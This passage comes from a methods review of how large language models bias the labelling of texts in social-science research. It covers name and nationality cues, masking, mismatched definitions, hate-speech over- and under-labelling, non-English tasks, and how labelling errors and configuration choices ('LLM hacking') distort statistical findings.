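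Yeste and colleagues showed an open-weight OpenAI model 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, with the author hidden or with any of the three leaders named. The model answered as one of 791 invented citizens. On a scale from −1 to +1, support for the same posts was 0.10 lower when they were attributed to Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo than when the author was hidden, and 0.19 lower when they were attributed to Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party Vox. The model was simulating opinions rather than assigning labels, so a name might well have less effect on a model that is following a codebook.

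### Nationality, AI sources and filenames

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of sources. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then scored their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100% under ten conditions, producing 192,000 scores. The prompt either named no source or attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an AI model in general, or one of the four models by name.

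When no source was given, the average score was above 90% for every combination of models, partly because models tend to write moderate statements that other models can accept. On Taiwan's sovereignty, the most divisive topic, some averages fell well below 80% even without a source.

All four models gave the statements lower scores when they were attributed to "a person from China". Over the whole dataset, the drop was largest for DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, at 6.2 points. For statements on international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek and 14.2 for Grok 2, but only 2.6 for o3-mini.

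Germani and Spitale conclude that the models were partly scoring whether a statement matched the position they associated with the person's country. DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 cut its score for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare from 95% to 0% when it was attributed to an American. A general dislike of Chinese sources does not explain the results well, since DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese people.

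If they are right, the error will be worst for people who disagree with their government. In a study of Chinese dissidents' posts, the model could label their arguments weak or implausible simply because the prompt said the writers were from China.

Naming an AI source had much less effect. Three of the models lowered their scores by less than one point, and o3-mini raised its scores by 0.6. Ratings of quality may be more sensitive to this cue than ratings of agreement. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges (2026)* cites earlier work in which models rated texts highest when they were labelled as written by an expert, followed by a human, an AI and an unknown author.

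Newer models still react to such cues. For *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He ran the test in late October 2026 and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model scored each version 152 times. The average effects were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points. Compared with his own first name, Sergey, the name Chen lowered scores by about 0.05 points in two of the models and did not lower them in the third.

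The effects on some single documents were larger than these averages. Gemini scored one document 0.24 points higher under Chen than under Sergey, and another 0.35 points lower. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by AI, all three models gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points higher under human names than under AI names, but the effect of a filename again varied from text to text. For Claude, only about 18% of the variation due to filenames was the same across texts. Such shifts may cancel out in a comparison between groups, but not necessarily if the groups write about different things.

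The effect of a label can also depend on how the document is given to the model. Labelling one document as Claude's raised Claude's score by about 0.7 points when Popov put the filename and text directly into the prompt, but lowered it by about 0.3 when he uploaded the same document as a file. The second figure comes from a small side test, but it suggests that finding no bias under one configuration is weak evidence that there is none under another.

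### Masking the cue

The obvious remedy is to hide the cue, which is simple when the cue is separate from the text. Researchers can keep the author's name, party and country in their own spreadsheet until the labelling is done, and replace informative filenames with random numbers. Hiding a party label works better than asking the model to ignore it.

Names inside the text are harder to remove. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models (2026)* uses a program that replaces each name with a category and a number. "London" becomes location 1 throughout a document, and "Berlin" becomes location 2. The program finds just over 91% of the identifying details. If its misses are independent, it has about a 62% chance of removing all the identifying details from a text that contains five. A program that misses unfamiliar names more often would also leave some groups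 more exposed than others.

A post's content can reveal its author even when the masking is perfect. Yeste and colleagues removed the leaders' names, parties, hashtags and account names from the Spanish posts, but a post written on behalf of the government could only come from Sánchez. A simple keyword rule flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one of the three names, and it missed more such posts than it caught.

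Masking can also remove information needed to label a text correctly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used GPT-4o mini to estimate how likely companies were to have their credit ratings cut, based on transcripts of their calls with investors. The estimates predicted actual downgrades better when the transcripts were intact than when placeholders replaced names, numbers and places. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the outcomes. The placeholders hid some evidence altogether, but more than half of the loss came from passages that the model still cited and interpreted differently once the details were masked. For example, what a plan to lay off 10,000 people implies about credit risk depends on whether the company is a failing shop chain or a profitable technology company.

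That test was harsher than most social science would require, because the masking removed figures as well as names. It still shows that a difference between the labels for original and masked texts is hard to interpret, since the masking may have removed a bias or some useful context. Wu and colleagues could tell which, because they knew which companies had later been downgraded. A researcher labelling hostility has no such outcome to check against, so would need careful human coding instead.

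Whether to mask the party's name therefore depends on what the codebook is meant to capture. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be welcoming or threatening depending on the party. The party is legitimate evidence if the labels are meant to record what voters would have understood. But if researchers want to compare how the parties write, some of the measured difference would come from the party's name rather than the text, so masking is better even if it produces more "neutral" or "unclear" labels.

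Researchers have no such choice with dialect, because it is part of the text. They could have a model rewrite everything in standard English first, but that might change the tone, and the labels would then describe the new version. Kondapally and colleagues tried two other remedies. The gaps shrank in most cases when they told the models to rate both dialects fairly, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. They also retrained a small Llama model to give each AAL tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this reduced the gap for half of the traits but widened it for aggression and rudeness, the two that matter most in a study of hostility.

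## Labels that reflect the model's own definitions and inhibitions

Words like "toxic" and "protest" appear often in a model's training text, and the model may apply the meaning it learned there instead of the definition in the researcher's codebook, an error called concept substitution. Post-training may also make a model reluctant to use a label such as "hate speech", or too quick to use it. Both errors can occur even when the researcher hides every clue to a text's author, such as a name, a dialect or a party label.

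### Whether models follow the definition they receive

"You are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but it is not hate speech because it doesn't attack a protected group. This example comes from *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a plain-language account by three researchers at the California Institute of Technology of their experiments.

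In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five collections of posts and comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and used embeddings to measure how close the explanation was to the collection's definition. On the same collection, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and collection, including a sixth collection, so closeness accounts for about a sixth of the variance in accuracy. How well a model could complete the texts from memory did not predict its accuracy. Asking for an explanation is an easy first check because it needs no human labels, but it is only a rough guide.

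Adding the correct definition to a prompt that had only named the category raised the models' average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. The models changed 11.3% of their labels, so they must have corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made nearly 5% wrong that had been right. Across the prompts with extra instructions or examples, they corrected only 34.8% of their original errors, and only 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%.

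Yet the models' labels did change when Casanova and colleagues swapped in wrong definitions, taken from other collections. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, lowered the share of texts the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones raised it by 9 to 13. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate that the definition was wrong.

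These results fit together if a definition mainly changes how readily a model flags texts and has less effect on how it ranks them by toxicity. One of the study's measures supports this reading, since the chance that a model rated a toxic text as more likely to be toxic than a harmless one was 0.87 without a definition and 0.86 with one. If a researcher adjusts the definition until the model flags a plausible share of posts, the model may therefore still flag the wrong ones.

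Some of the models' apparent errors may be the human coders' mistakes. Accuracy was 82.6% with one of the wrong definitions, slightly higher than with the right one, which suggests that the coders had not followed their own definitions closely. The models also date from 2023 to 2025. In the test by Asirvatham and colleagues, GPT-5 followed a narrow definition of "pro environment" well, although distinguishing wildlife from clean energy is easier than distinguishing rudeness from hate.

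Newer models do better when the codebook is clear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models apply codebooks from 14 political science studies, and coded the same texts themselves. On one task, about the domestic politics of a rival country, the three researchers agreed with each other at only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they wrote clearer rules on what to include, what to exclude and how to treat mixed cases, their own agreement rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them at 0.54 to 0.64. Two models with about 7 billion parameters got worse.

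The researchers had written the new rules and were coding the same 100 texts again, so their own improvement proves little. The models had no such advantage, and their improvement is good evidence that much of the earlier disagreement came from the codebook.

### Accurate labels for the wrong concept

A human coder who gets a vague instruction tends to ask questions, such as whether a strike counts as a protest, while a model just returns a label. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that this tempts researchers to skip defining their concepts. They compared the definitions of "protest" in well-known codebooks, including those of ACLED (a hand-coded dataset on political violence), CAMEO (a scheme used in several machine-coded datasets) and the Crowd Counting Consortium (which records protests in the United States).

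| Does it count as a protest? | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting | No, at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Violence by the protesters | No | Yes, as a subclass | Yes |
| Online protest | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Strike | No, unless people also demonstrate | Yes, as a subclass | Not recorded |

A report that young people "smashed the windows of businesses" is therefore a protest under some codebooks but not under ACLED's. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes a dataset on Pakistan that instead excludes all non-violent protests. None of these definitions is wrong, but if researchers ask a model only whether an article describes a protest, the label depends on the model's own definition.

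Halterman and Keith simulated how this can affect a finding. They generated data for 10,000 imaginary news articles to study how protests affect the vote against a government. Peaceful protests raised that vote by 1 point on an arbitrary scale, and violent events lowered it by 5. A complete codebook excluded violent events, but an incomplete one did not mention violence, so coders using the incomplete version counted both kinds of event as protests.

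In their settings, about 14.4% of articles describe a peaceful protest and 5% a violent event. Under the incomplete codebook, violent events therefore make up 25.7% of the "protests", and the estimated effect is about

0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5) = −0.54.

The study would conclude that protests help the government, even though the peaceful protests it was meant to study hurt the government. A more accurate model would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. Comparing the labels with a gold sample would not help either, because human coders using the same codebook would count the same violent events.

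The size of this error depends on the numbers Halterman and Keith chose. With these shares, the sign reverses only if a violent event lowers the vote by nearly three times as much as a peaceful protest raises it. If both kinds of event had the same effect, leaving out the rule would cause no error. Halterman and Keith also describe the estimate from the complete codebook as unbiased, but their settings imply about 1.29 instead of 1, because the violent events stay in the comparison group and pull its average down. Even with a good definition of protest, the researcher would also have to label violence and include it in the analysis.

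### Avoiding or overusing a sensitive label

Developers train models not to write hateful or offensive text, and this training may affect how readily a model calls someone else's text hateful. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte had three models of about 7 billion parameters label tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony, using four prompts for each task. The table shows the results for the most sensitive tasks with the plainest prompt.

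| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets missed | 72.9% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Other tweets called offensive | 3.1% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Hateful tweets missed | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Other tweets called hateful | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| Measured share of hateful tweets (human labels: 43.0%) | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Measured share against abortion (human labels: 67.5%) | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

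Kotte calls Zephyr's tendency to under-label tweets as offensive "leniency bias", and the tendency of Mistral and Qwen to label ordinary tweets as hateful "overcorrection". A hate speech study that used Mistral would have reported that three quarters of a collection was hateful, when human coders labelled less than half of it that way.

All three models erred in the same direction on abortion, labeling many tweets that opposed it as "none", the category for tweets that take no side. Kotte calls this "neutrality bias". Two thirds of the 280 tweets opposed abortion, but a study that used any of these models to label them would have reported that only a minority did.

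Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. One prompt told the model that it was committed to safety and fairness, one described it as a mere sorting function, and one let it reason before answering. Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion ranged from 37.1% with the safety prompt to 53.9% with reasoning. The latter was the best result of any model, but it was still nearly 14 points too low. With reasoning, Zephyr missed 20.2% of hateful tweets instead of 31.6%, but the other two models missed slightly more than before.

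The results are consistent with an effect of post-training, but the design cannot isolate that effect because the three models also differ in their original training data and in other respects. All three are small, and larger models may have weaker or different inhibitions.

Concept substitution could also explain part of the pattern. Kotte's prompts named the categories without defining them, and a model with a broad idea of hate speech would flag too many tweets even if it had no inhibitions. Running the same models before and after post-training, with a full codebook in the prompt, would help separate the two causes. A researcher who only needs good labels can use a small gold sample to find the direction of the error, which matters more for that purpose than its cause.

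### A correct total from wrong labels

Zephyr's estimate for hate speech matches the human figure of 43.0% exactly, but only because its errors cancelled out. Of the 500 tweets in the sample, 215 were hateful and 285 were not. Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, which is about 68 tweets in each case.

Nearly a third of the tweets it flagged were harmless. Anyone who used the flagged tweets to study what hateful tweets say, or whom they attack, would have a badly contaminated sample.

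The total is also right only at this prevalence. If the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label 33% of tweets as hateful in a collection where 20% were, and 51% in a collection where 60% were. If a platform cut hate speech from 43% to 20% of its posts, Zephyr's labels would show a drop of 10 points instead of 23. A researcher who had checked Zephyr's total against human labels only at the start would miss this error, because the totals matched then.

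### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

The studies so far used short public texts, mostly in English. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) used open-ended interviews with 2,407 Rohingya refugee and local parents in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. The researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two versions of Llama 2 to apply 19 of the codes to machine translations of the answers. Each prompt contained detailed instructions and four worked examples.

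They also trained a separate small classifier for each code on part of the sociologists' work, and tested all the models on 200 other interviews. The classifiers averaged an F1 score of 0.54, ChatGPT 0.41 and the Llama models below 0.30. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The classifiers' accuracy was 96.9% and ChatGPT's was 90.9%. The accuracy gap looks small only because most codes are rare, so a model can be right about most answers by not applying the code.

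The language models applied most codes too often. The sociologists had found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but ChatGPT found them about 3 times as often. Concept substitution may partly explain this. The sociologists used "ambition" for concrete goals, such as becoming a doctor, and "aspiration" for values, such as living with dignity, but in everyday English the two words are almost synonyms.

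Ashwin and colleagues also tested whether a model's errors on each code were related to the interviewees' characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. They found such a relationship for many of the 19 codes with the language models, but for only one with the small classifiers.

The findings on low educational ambition changed with who or what coded the interviews. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed it more often than local residents, and the child's sex made no clear difference. With ChatGPT's codes, the difference between refugees and residents disappeared, and parents seemed to have lower ambitions when their eldest child was a boy. When the trained classifier extended the human coding to more interviews, the results gave weak evidence of the opposite.

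The small classifiers had a great advantage because they had learned from hundreds of interviews with the same population, coded by the same sociologists. They could pick up how these parents talked about school and religion and how the coders applied each rule. ChatGPT had a written definition, four examples and whatever its training text contained about Rohingya families, which was probably very little. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of local training data than of the effect of model size. A large model trained on the same codes might have done as well or better.

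The models in the 2023 version are now old, so the exact error rates are out of date, but the test itself, which relates errors to the traits of the people in the study, works for any model. The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), adds Llama 3 to its keywords and still concludes that model labels can lead to misleading findings. It softens the advice to train a classifier on the human codes, from "probably preferable" to "may be preferable".

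### Political leaning

*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) notes that language models often lean left-liberal when they answer political questions, and argues that this could skew political labels and under-represent some viewpoints. That is plausible, but a model's opinions are weak evidence that its labels are biased, because a person with strong views can still sort newspaper articles correctly.

The direction of labelling errors can vary by topic. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked several models to label news articles as left, right or centre. On articles about elections, every model made more errors towards the right. On articles about race, all but GPT made more errors towards the left, and on abortion there was no clear lean. A researcher could not correct such labels by shifting them all in the same direction, and comparisons between topics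 would be unreliable even with a single model.

The problem is worse when the labels are undefined. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to label about 22,000 articles "Left", "Right" or "Centre", and deliberately left the terms undefined. The articles came from the BBC and the Guardian and covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the years before them. DeepSeek placed the coverage further to the left than Gemini and BERT (an older kind of language model) did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the models have different worldviews. The models may also have placed the centre differently, since it varies between countries, and without a definition nobody can say which model was right.

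Models can rate partisanship well when the scale is well specified. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to score American news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The model's scores correlated at 0.92 with the average of three trained coders' scores. Correlation does not detect a constant shift, so GPT-4o could have scored every segment 10 points too liberal and the correlation would still be 0.92.

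Model labels can exaggerate a relationship even when they get its direction right. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) estimated how much an article's tone towards a topic affects whether annotators see it as left-wing or right-wing. Labels from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 regularly gave larger effects than labels from human experts, although the direction was reliable on partisan topics. The models may rely more than experts do on stereotypes about what each side likes and dislikes. Further training of GPT-4o-mini often brought the effects closer to the human ones.

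### Languages other than English

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did substantially worse in Bangla (Bengali), Turkish and Marathi than in English. The errors can fall mainly on the labels that matter most. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), models labelling Bangla social media posts tended to default to answers such as "No" and "Neutral". On average, they missed 80% of the posts that people had labelled hateful and 75% of those they had labelled sarcastic.

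Those figures are rough because they come from only 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic posts. They resemble the leniency that Kotte found in English. The cause could be inhibition, the model's poor Bengali, or both. If the same model misses fewer hateful posts in English, a Bengali forum will look milder than an equally hateful English one.

Combining several models does not reliably correct their biases. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merged hate speech labels from four models by averaging and by majority vote. The merged labels did relatively poorly for Vietnamese and Spanish, which the paper attributes to all four models being centred on English.

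Researchers can instead translate the texts into English first. To find out whether this changes the labels, they can run the original texts and their translations through the same prompt, as *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) does with Luxembourgish news comments translated into English, French and German. Any difference in the labels must then come from the language or the translation. But Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, points out that a translation can keep a sentence's meaning but lose its cultural sense. If so, the labels could agree across all the languages and still be wrong.

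Researchers need to test a model in the language of their study, even if it has already been tested in English. Zaghouani cites Naous and Xu (2025), who found that models handled Western names and products better than Arab ones, and that the gap was larger in Arabic than in English. However, Rathje and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT worked well for psychological text analysis in 12 languages. A study in another language needs a gold sample coded by people who know the language and the place. Zaghouani notes that such coders are often hard to find, which is one reason researchers turn to a model.

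## How selection and labelling errors become wrong findings

Errors in searching, filtering and labelling all affect the results a study reports, such as a difference between two groups, a trend or a regression coefficient. Readers see these results but rarely the labels behind them. Simple algebra shows how far the errors shift a result, and large replications show how often that changes a conclusion.

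### Comparing two groups

Measured prevalence equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, where p is the true prevalence. If two groups have the same error rates, subtracting one group's measured prevalence from the other's cancels the FPR and leaves the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. This is why the gap between the two search systems shrank. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 17. Equal error rates can't create a gap between groups with the same true prevalence, and they reverse a real gap only if the model does worse than guessing, with a TPR below its FPR. They mainly reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a gap that has shrunk to a fraction k of its true size takes roughly 1/k² times as many texts, so a factor of 0.85 requires about 38% more texts and a factor of 0.5 requires four times as many.

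If the error rates differ between groups A and B, the formula for the gap gains two terms:

measured gap = (TPR_A − FPR_A) × (p_B − p_A) + p_B × (TPR_B − TPR_A) + (1 − p_B) × (FPR_B − FPR_A).

The first term is the shrunken true gap. The other two depend on how differently the model treats the groups, and they remain even when the groups are identical. In the table, 30% of A's posts and 50% of B's oppose a policy, and the model labels A's posts with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%.

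| TPR for B | FPR for B | Measured, A | Measured, B | Measured gap (true gap: 20 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 17 |
| 90% | 15% | 30.5% | 52.5% | 22 |
| 70% | 5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 7 |
| 50% | 5% | 30.5% | 27.5% | −3 |

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* cites a finding by Ludwig and colleagues that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias an estimate by an arbitrary amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. When the estimate is a simple difference in shares between two groups, the bias is limited but can still be large. If each group wrote half the texts, errors in 5% of the labels can change the difference by up to 10 percentage points. If one group wrote only a tenth of the texts and all the errors are in that group, they can change it by 50 points.

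### From a 20-point gap to 7 points

In the earlier keyword example, the search found 4,000 of group A's posts and 2,000 of group B's. Suppose a relevance filter then keeps 95% of A's posts and 85% of B's, perhaps because B's members write shorter posts, and a model labels the posts it keeps with the error rates in the third row of the table above.

| Stage | A's posts | A opposed | B's posts | B opposed | Gap | Overall opposition |
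|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant posts | 5,000 | 30% | 5,000 | 50% | 20 | 40.0% |
| After the search | 4,000 | 30% | 2,000 | 50% | 20 | 36.7% |
| After the filter | 3,800 | 30% | 1,700 | 50% | 20 | 36.2% |
| After labelling | 3,800 | 30.5% | 1,700 | 37.5% | 7 | 32.7% |

The search and the filter lower the overall figure by almost 4 points but do not change the 20-point gap between the two groups. Labelling lowers the overall figure by another 3.5 points and shrinks the gap to 7 points, even though about 90% of the labels are correct. Weighting the two groups equally would correct the selection error, but the overall figure would still be only 34%.

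The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 4.3 to 9.7 points, far below the true value of 20.

The gap remains after selection only because the example assumes that, within each group, a post's chance of passing the search and the filter is unrelated to the opinion in it. If the filter instead keeps 95% of B's supportive posts but only 75% of the opposed ones, it still keeps 1,700 of B's posts, but only 44% of them are opposed, and the model labels 33.7% of them as opposed. The measured gap falls to about 3 points.

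### Labels in a regression

Researchers often use a regression to relate labels to other variables, such as the writer's age. When the label is the outcome and the error rates are the same for everyone, every slope in a linear regression shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR, much as in the two-group case.

Many researchers analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. Its estimates also shrink, but by a different factor. In the example, the true odds of opposition are 2.33 times as high in group B as in group A. Equal error rates would reduce this ratio to 2.06, and the unequal ones to 1.37.

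When the label is the predictor, the loss also depends on how common the labelled class is. Suppose hostile posts get 10 more replies than others on average. Some of the posts labelled hostile are harmless, and some of the posts labelled harmless are hostile, so the two sets differ less than the true classes do. If the errors are unrelated to the number of replies,

measured effect = (precision − share of hostile posts among those labelled harmless) × true effect.

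The table shows how much of the true effect remains at a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2%, the rates for the model that compared reviewers' comments in the first section.

| True share of the class | Label as outcome (linear regression) | Label as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 21% |
| 5% | 84% | 58% |
| 20% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 84% | 85% |

If 1% of posts are hostile, the study would report about 2 extra replies instead of 10.

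Errors that are correlated with the outcome can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose hostility has no effect on how many replies a post gets. Half of the posts are long and average 14 replies, the other half are short and average 6, and 10% of each group is hostile. The model correctly flags 80% of the hostile posts, but it also wrongly flags 12% of the harmless long posts and 2% of the harmless short ones. The flagged posts will then average about 1.5 more replies than the rest, and the study will attribute this difference to hostility when it is due to length.

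Even errors unrelated to the outcome can mislead when the label is a control variable, included to remove its influence from another comparison. Suppose 40% of posts on one platform are hostile and 10% on another, and hostile posts get 10 more replies on both. The first platform's posts will average 3 more replies only because more of them are hostile. Controlling for hostility with perfect labels would reduce this difference to zero. If the labels caught 80% of hostile posts and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a platform effect of about 1.3 replies would remain. Fang and colleagues warn that imperfect labels can inflate or deflate p-values, and a spurious effect like this one can deflate them.

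### Testing 2,361 comparisons

The algebra does not show how large and uneven the errors are in practice. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured the errors' effect using 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with human labels. The texts included party manifestos, tweets, news articles and essays that 11-year-olds wrote in 1969 about their future lives. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

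They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran one logistic regression with the human labels and others with each configuration's labels, about 1.4 million in all. They called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups were the same. A model's conclusion could go wrong in four ways:

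| Error | With human labels | With the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | A significant difference |
| Type II (missed effect) | A significant difference | No significant difference |
| Type S (wrong sign) | A significant difference | A significant difference in the opposite direction |
| Type M (wrong magnitude) | A significant difference | The same direction but a different size |

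Their overall measure of risk is the sum of the rates of the first three errors, divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. It excludes Type M errors. The Type M column in the next table shows the average relative error in effect size for effects whose direction the model got right.

| Labels from | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M |
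|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | not given |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half, hardly better than random labels. Missed effects were more common than false positives, as expected if labelling errors usually shrink differences. But GPT-4o's false positive rate of 26% is far too high for errors that fall evenly on both groups, since random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time.

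The sizes of the effects were even less reliable. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, that difference was within 10% of the figure from human labels in only 2.7% of cases. Using these labels to compare the strength of two effects would be unreliable even if both effects were real.

### What predicted a wrong conclusion

The risk varied greatly by task. With GPT-4o, it was 2% for judging whether a Reddit joke was popular and 7% for judging whether news articles were relevant. It was 49% for identifying the political leaning of news articles and 52% for identifying where the 11-year-olds expected to live.

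Baumann and colleagues used another regression to find what these wrong conclusions had in common. The table shows each factor's share of the variation that the regression explained.

| Factor | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the human labels showed a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| The model's F1 score | 7.7% |
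| Which model it was | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt contained examples | 0.1% |
| Whether the prompt was detailed or brief | 0.01% |

A few changed labels can push a p-value across the 0.05 threshold if it is already close. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. Errors were also most common when the p-value from the model's labels was near 0.05, so researchers who have only those labels can treat such a value as a warning. However, some results with very small p-values were also false.

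High accuracy gave only partial protection. When the models labelled whether an essay mentioned being a housewife, some configurations had an F1 score of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. That dataset has only 489 essays, so a few changed labels could easily make a difference significant or hide it. On several tasks, however, the models also led to more wrong conclusions than randomly placed errors would have at the same F1 score, so the pattern of their errors was part of the problem. *Two Wrongs, No Right* argues that a model with a slightly lower F1 score may be better if it preserves the shares of the important classes.

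The wording of a prompt can change a result, despite the tiny figures for prompts. Those figures cover only two features of a prompt, its examples and its level of detail, and the regression had already accounted for the F1 score, which a good prompt can raise. The best and worst prompts for the same task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. However, neither adding examples nor writing longer instructions reliably prevents a wrong result.

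The whole regression also explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Low figures are common for yes-or-no outcomes, but a researcher still can't use these factors to tell with much confidence which conclusions are correct.

### Choosing a configuration to get a result

Researchers can also exploit this variation deliberately. In traditional p-hacking, someone tries one analysis after another until a result is significant and reports only that one. With a language model, they can do the same by rewording the prompt. Generating the labels is also cheap. All the GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini labels in the study of 37 tasks, along with the models' confidence ratings, cost about $520.

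Baumann and colleagues counted the hypotheses for which at least one configuration gave a particular wrong result:

| Wrong result | Any of the 18 models | Seven best models | Seven best, with two prompts agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 94% | 70% | 59% |
| Missed effect | 98% | 68% | 61% |
| Reversed effect | 68% | 20% | 13% |

The first column overstates the problem, because a competent peer reviewer might well question the use of a model with only a billion parameters. The second column is more realistic but still alarming, because a researcher using only well-regarded models could have produced a false positive for most of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

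The errors also cluster on particular hypotheses. Seven models with five prompts each make 35 configurations. If these had erred independently, each with a false positive rate of about 26%, almost every hypothesis would have had at least one false positive, but 30% had none. Because many configurations can give a false positive on the same hypothesis, agreement between two prompts, or between two models, is only modest evidence that a result is right.

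An honest researcher who picks one reasonable configuration and never tries another faces a milder version of the same problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that standard confidence intervals ignore the variation caused by the choice of prompt, model and settings, and that they miss the true value more often as the amount of data grows. Suppose the true share is about 50%, and the choice of configuration alone makes the measured share vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 500 texts, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 76% of the time. With 50,000 texts, the interval is a tenth as wide and contains the true value only about 12% of the time.

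### How far to trust these figures

Dallas Card's blog post *Language Model Hacking* is the most detailed reply. Card accepts that the choice of model and prompt can change a finding, but questions how the study of 37 tasks arrived at its error rates.

One of his objections is that it treats the human labels as correct. Crowd workers produced some of them, and a good model may be more reliable than a crowd worker. If so, some of the models' "errors" are corrections. This weakens the 31% figure but has less effect on the evidence about manipulation, because for most hypotheses different configurations supported opposite conclusions, which can't all have been right.

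Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The true share should be zero, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models judged on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the days to change people's diets, so the second day should be lower about half the time. They tried 11 configurations, some with leading instructions, on 20 models, and counted a result as false if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

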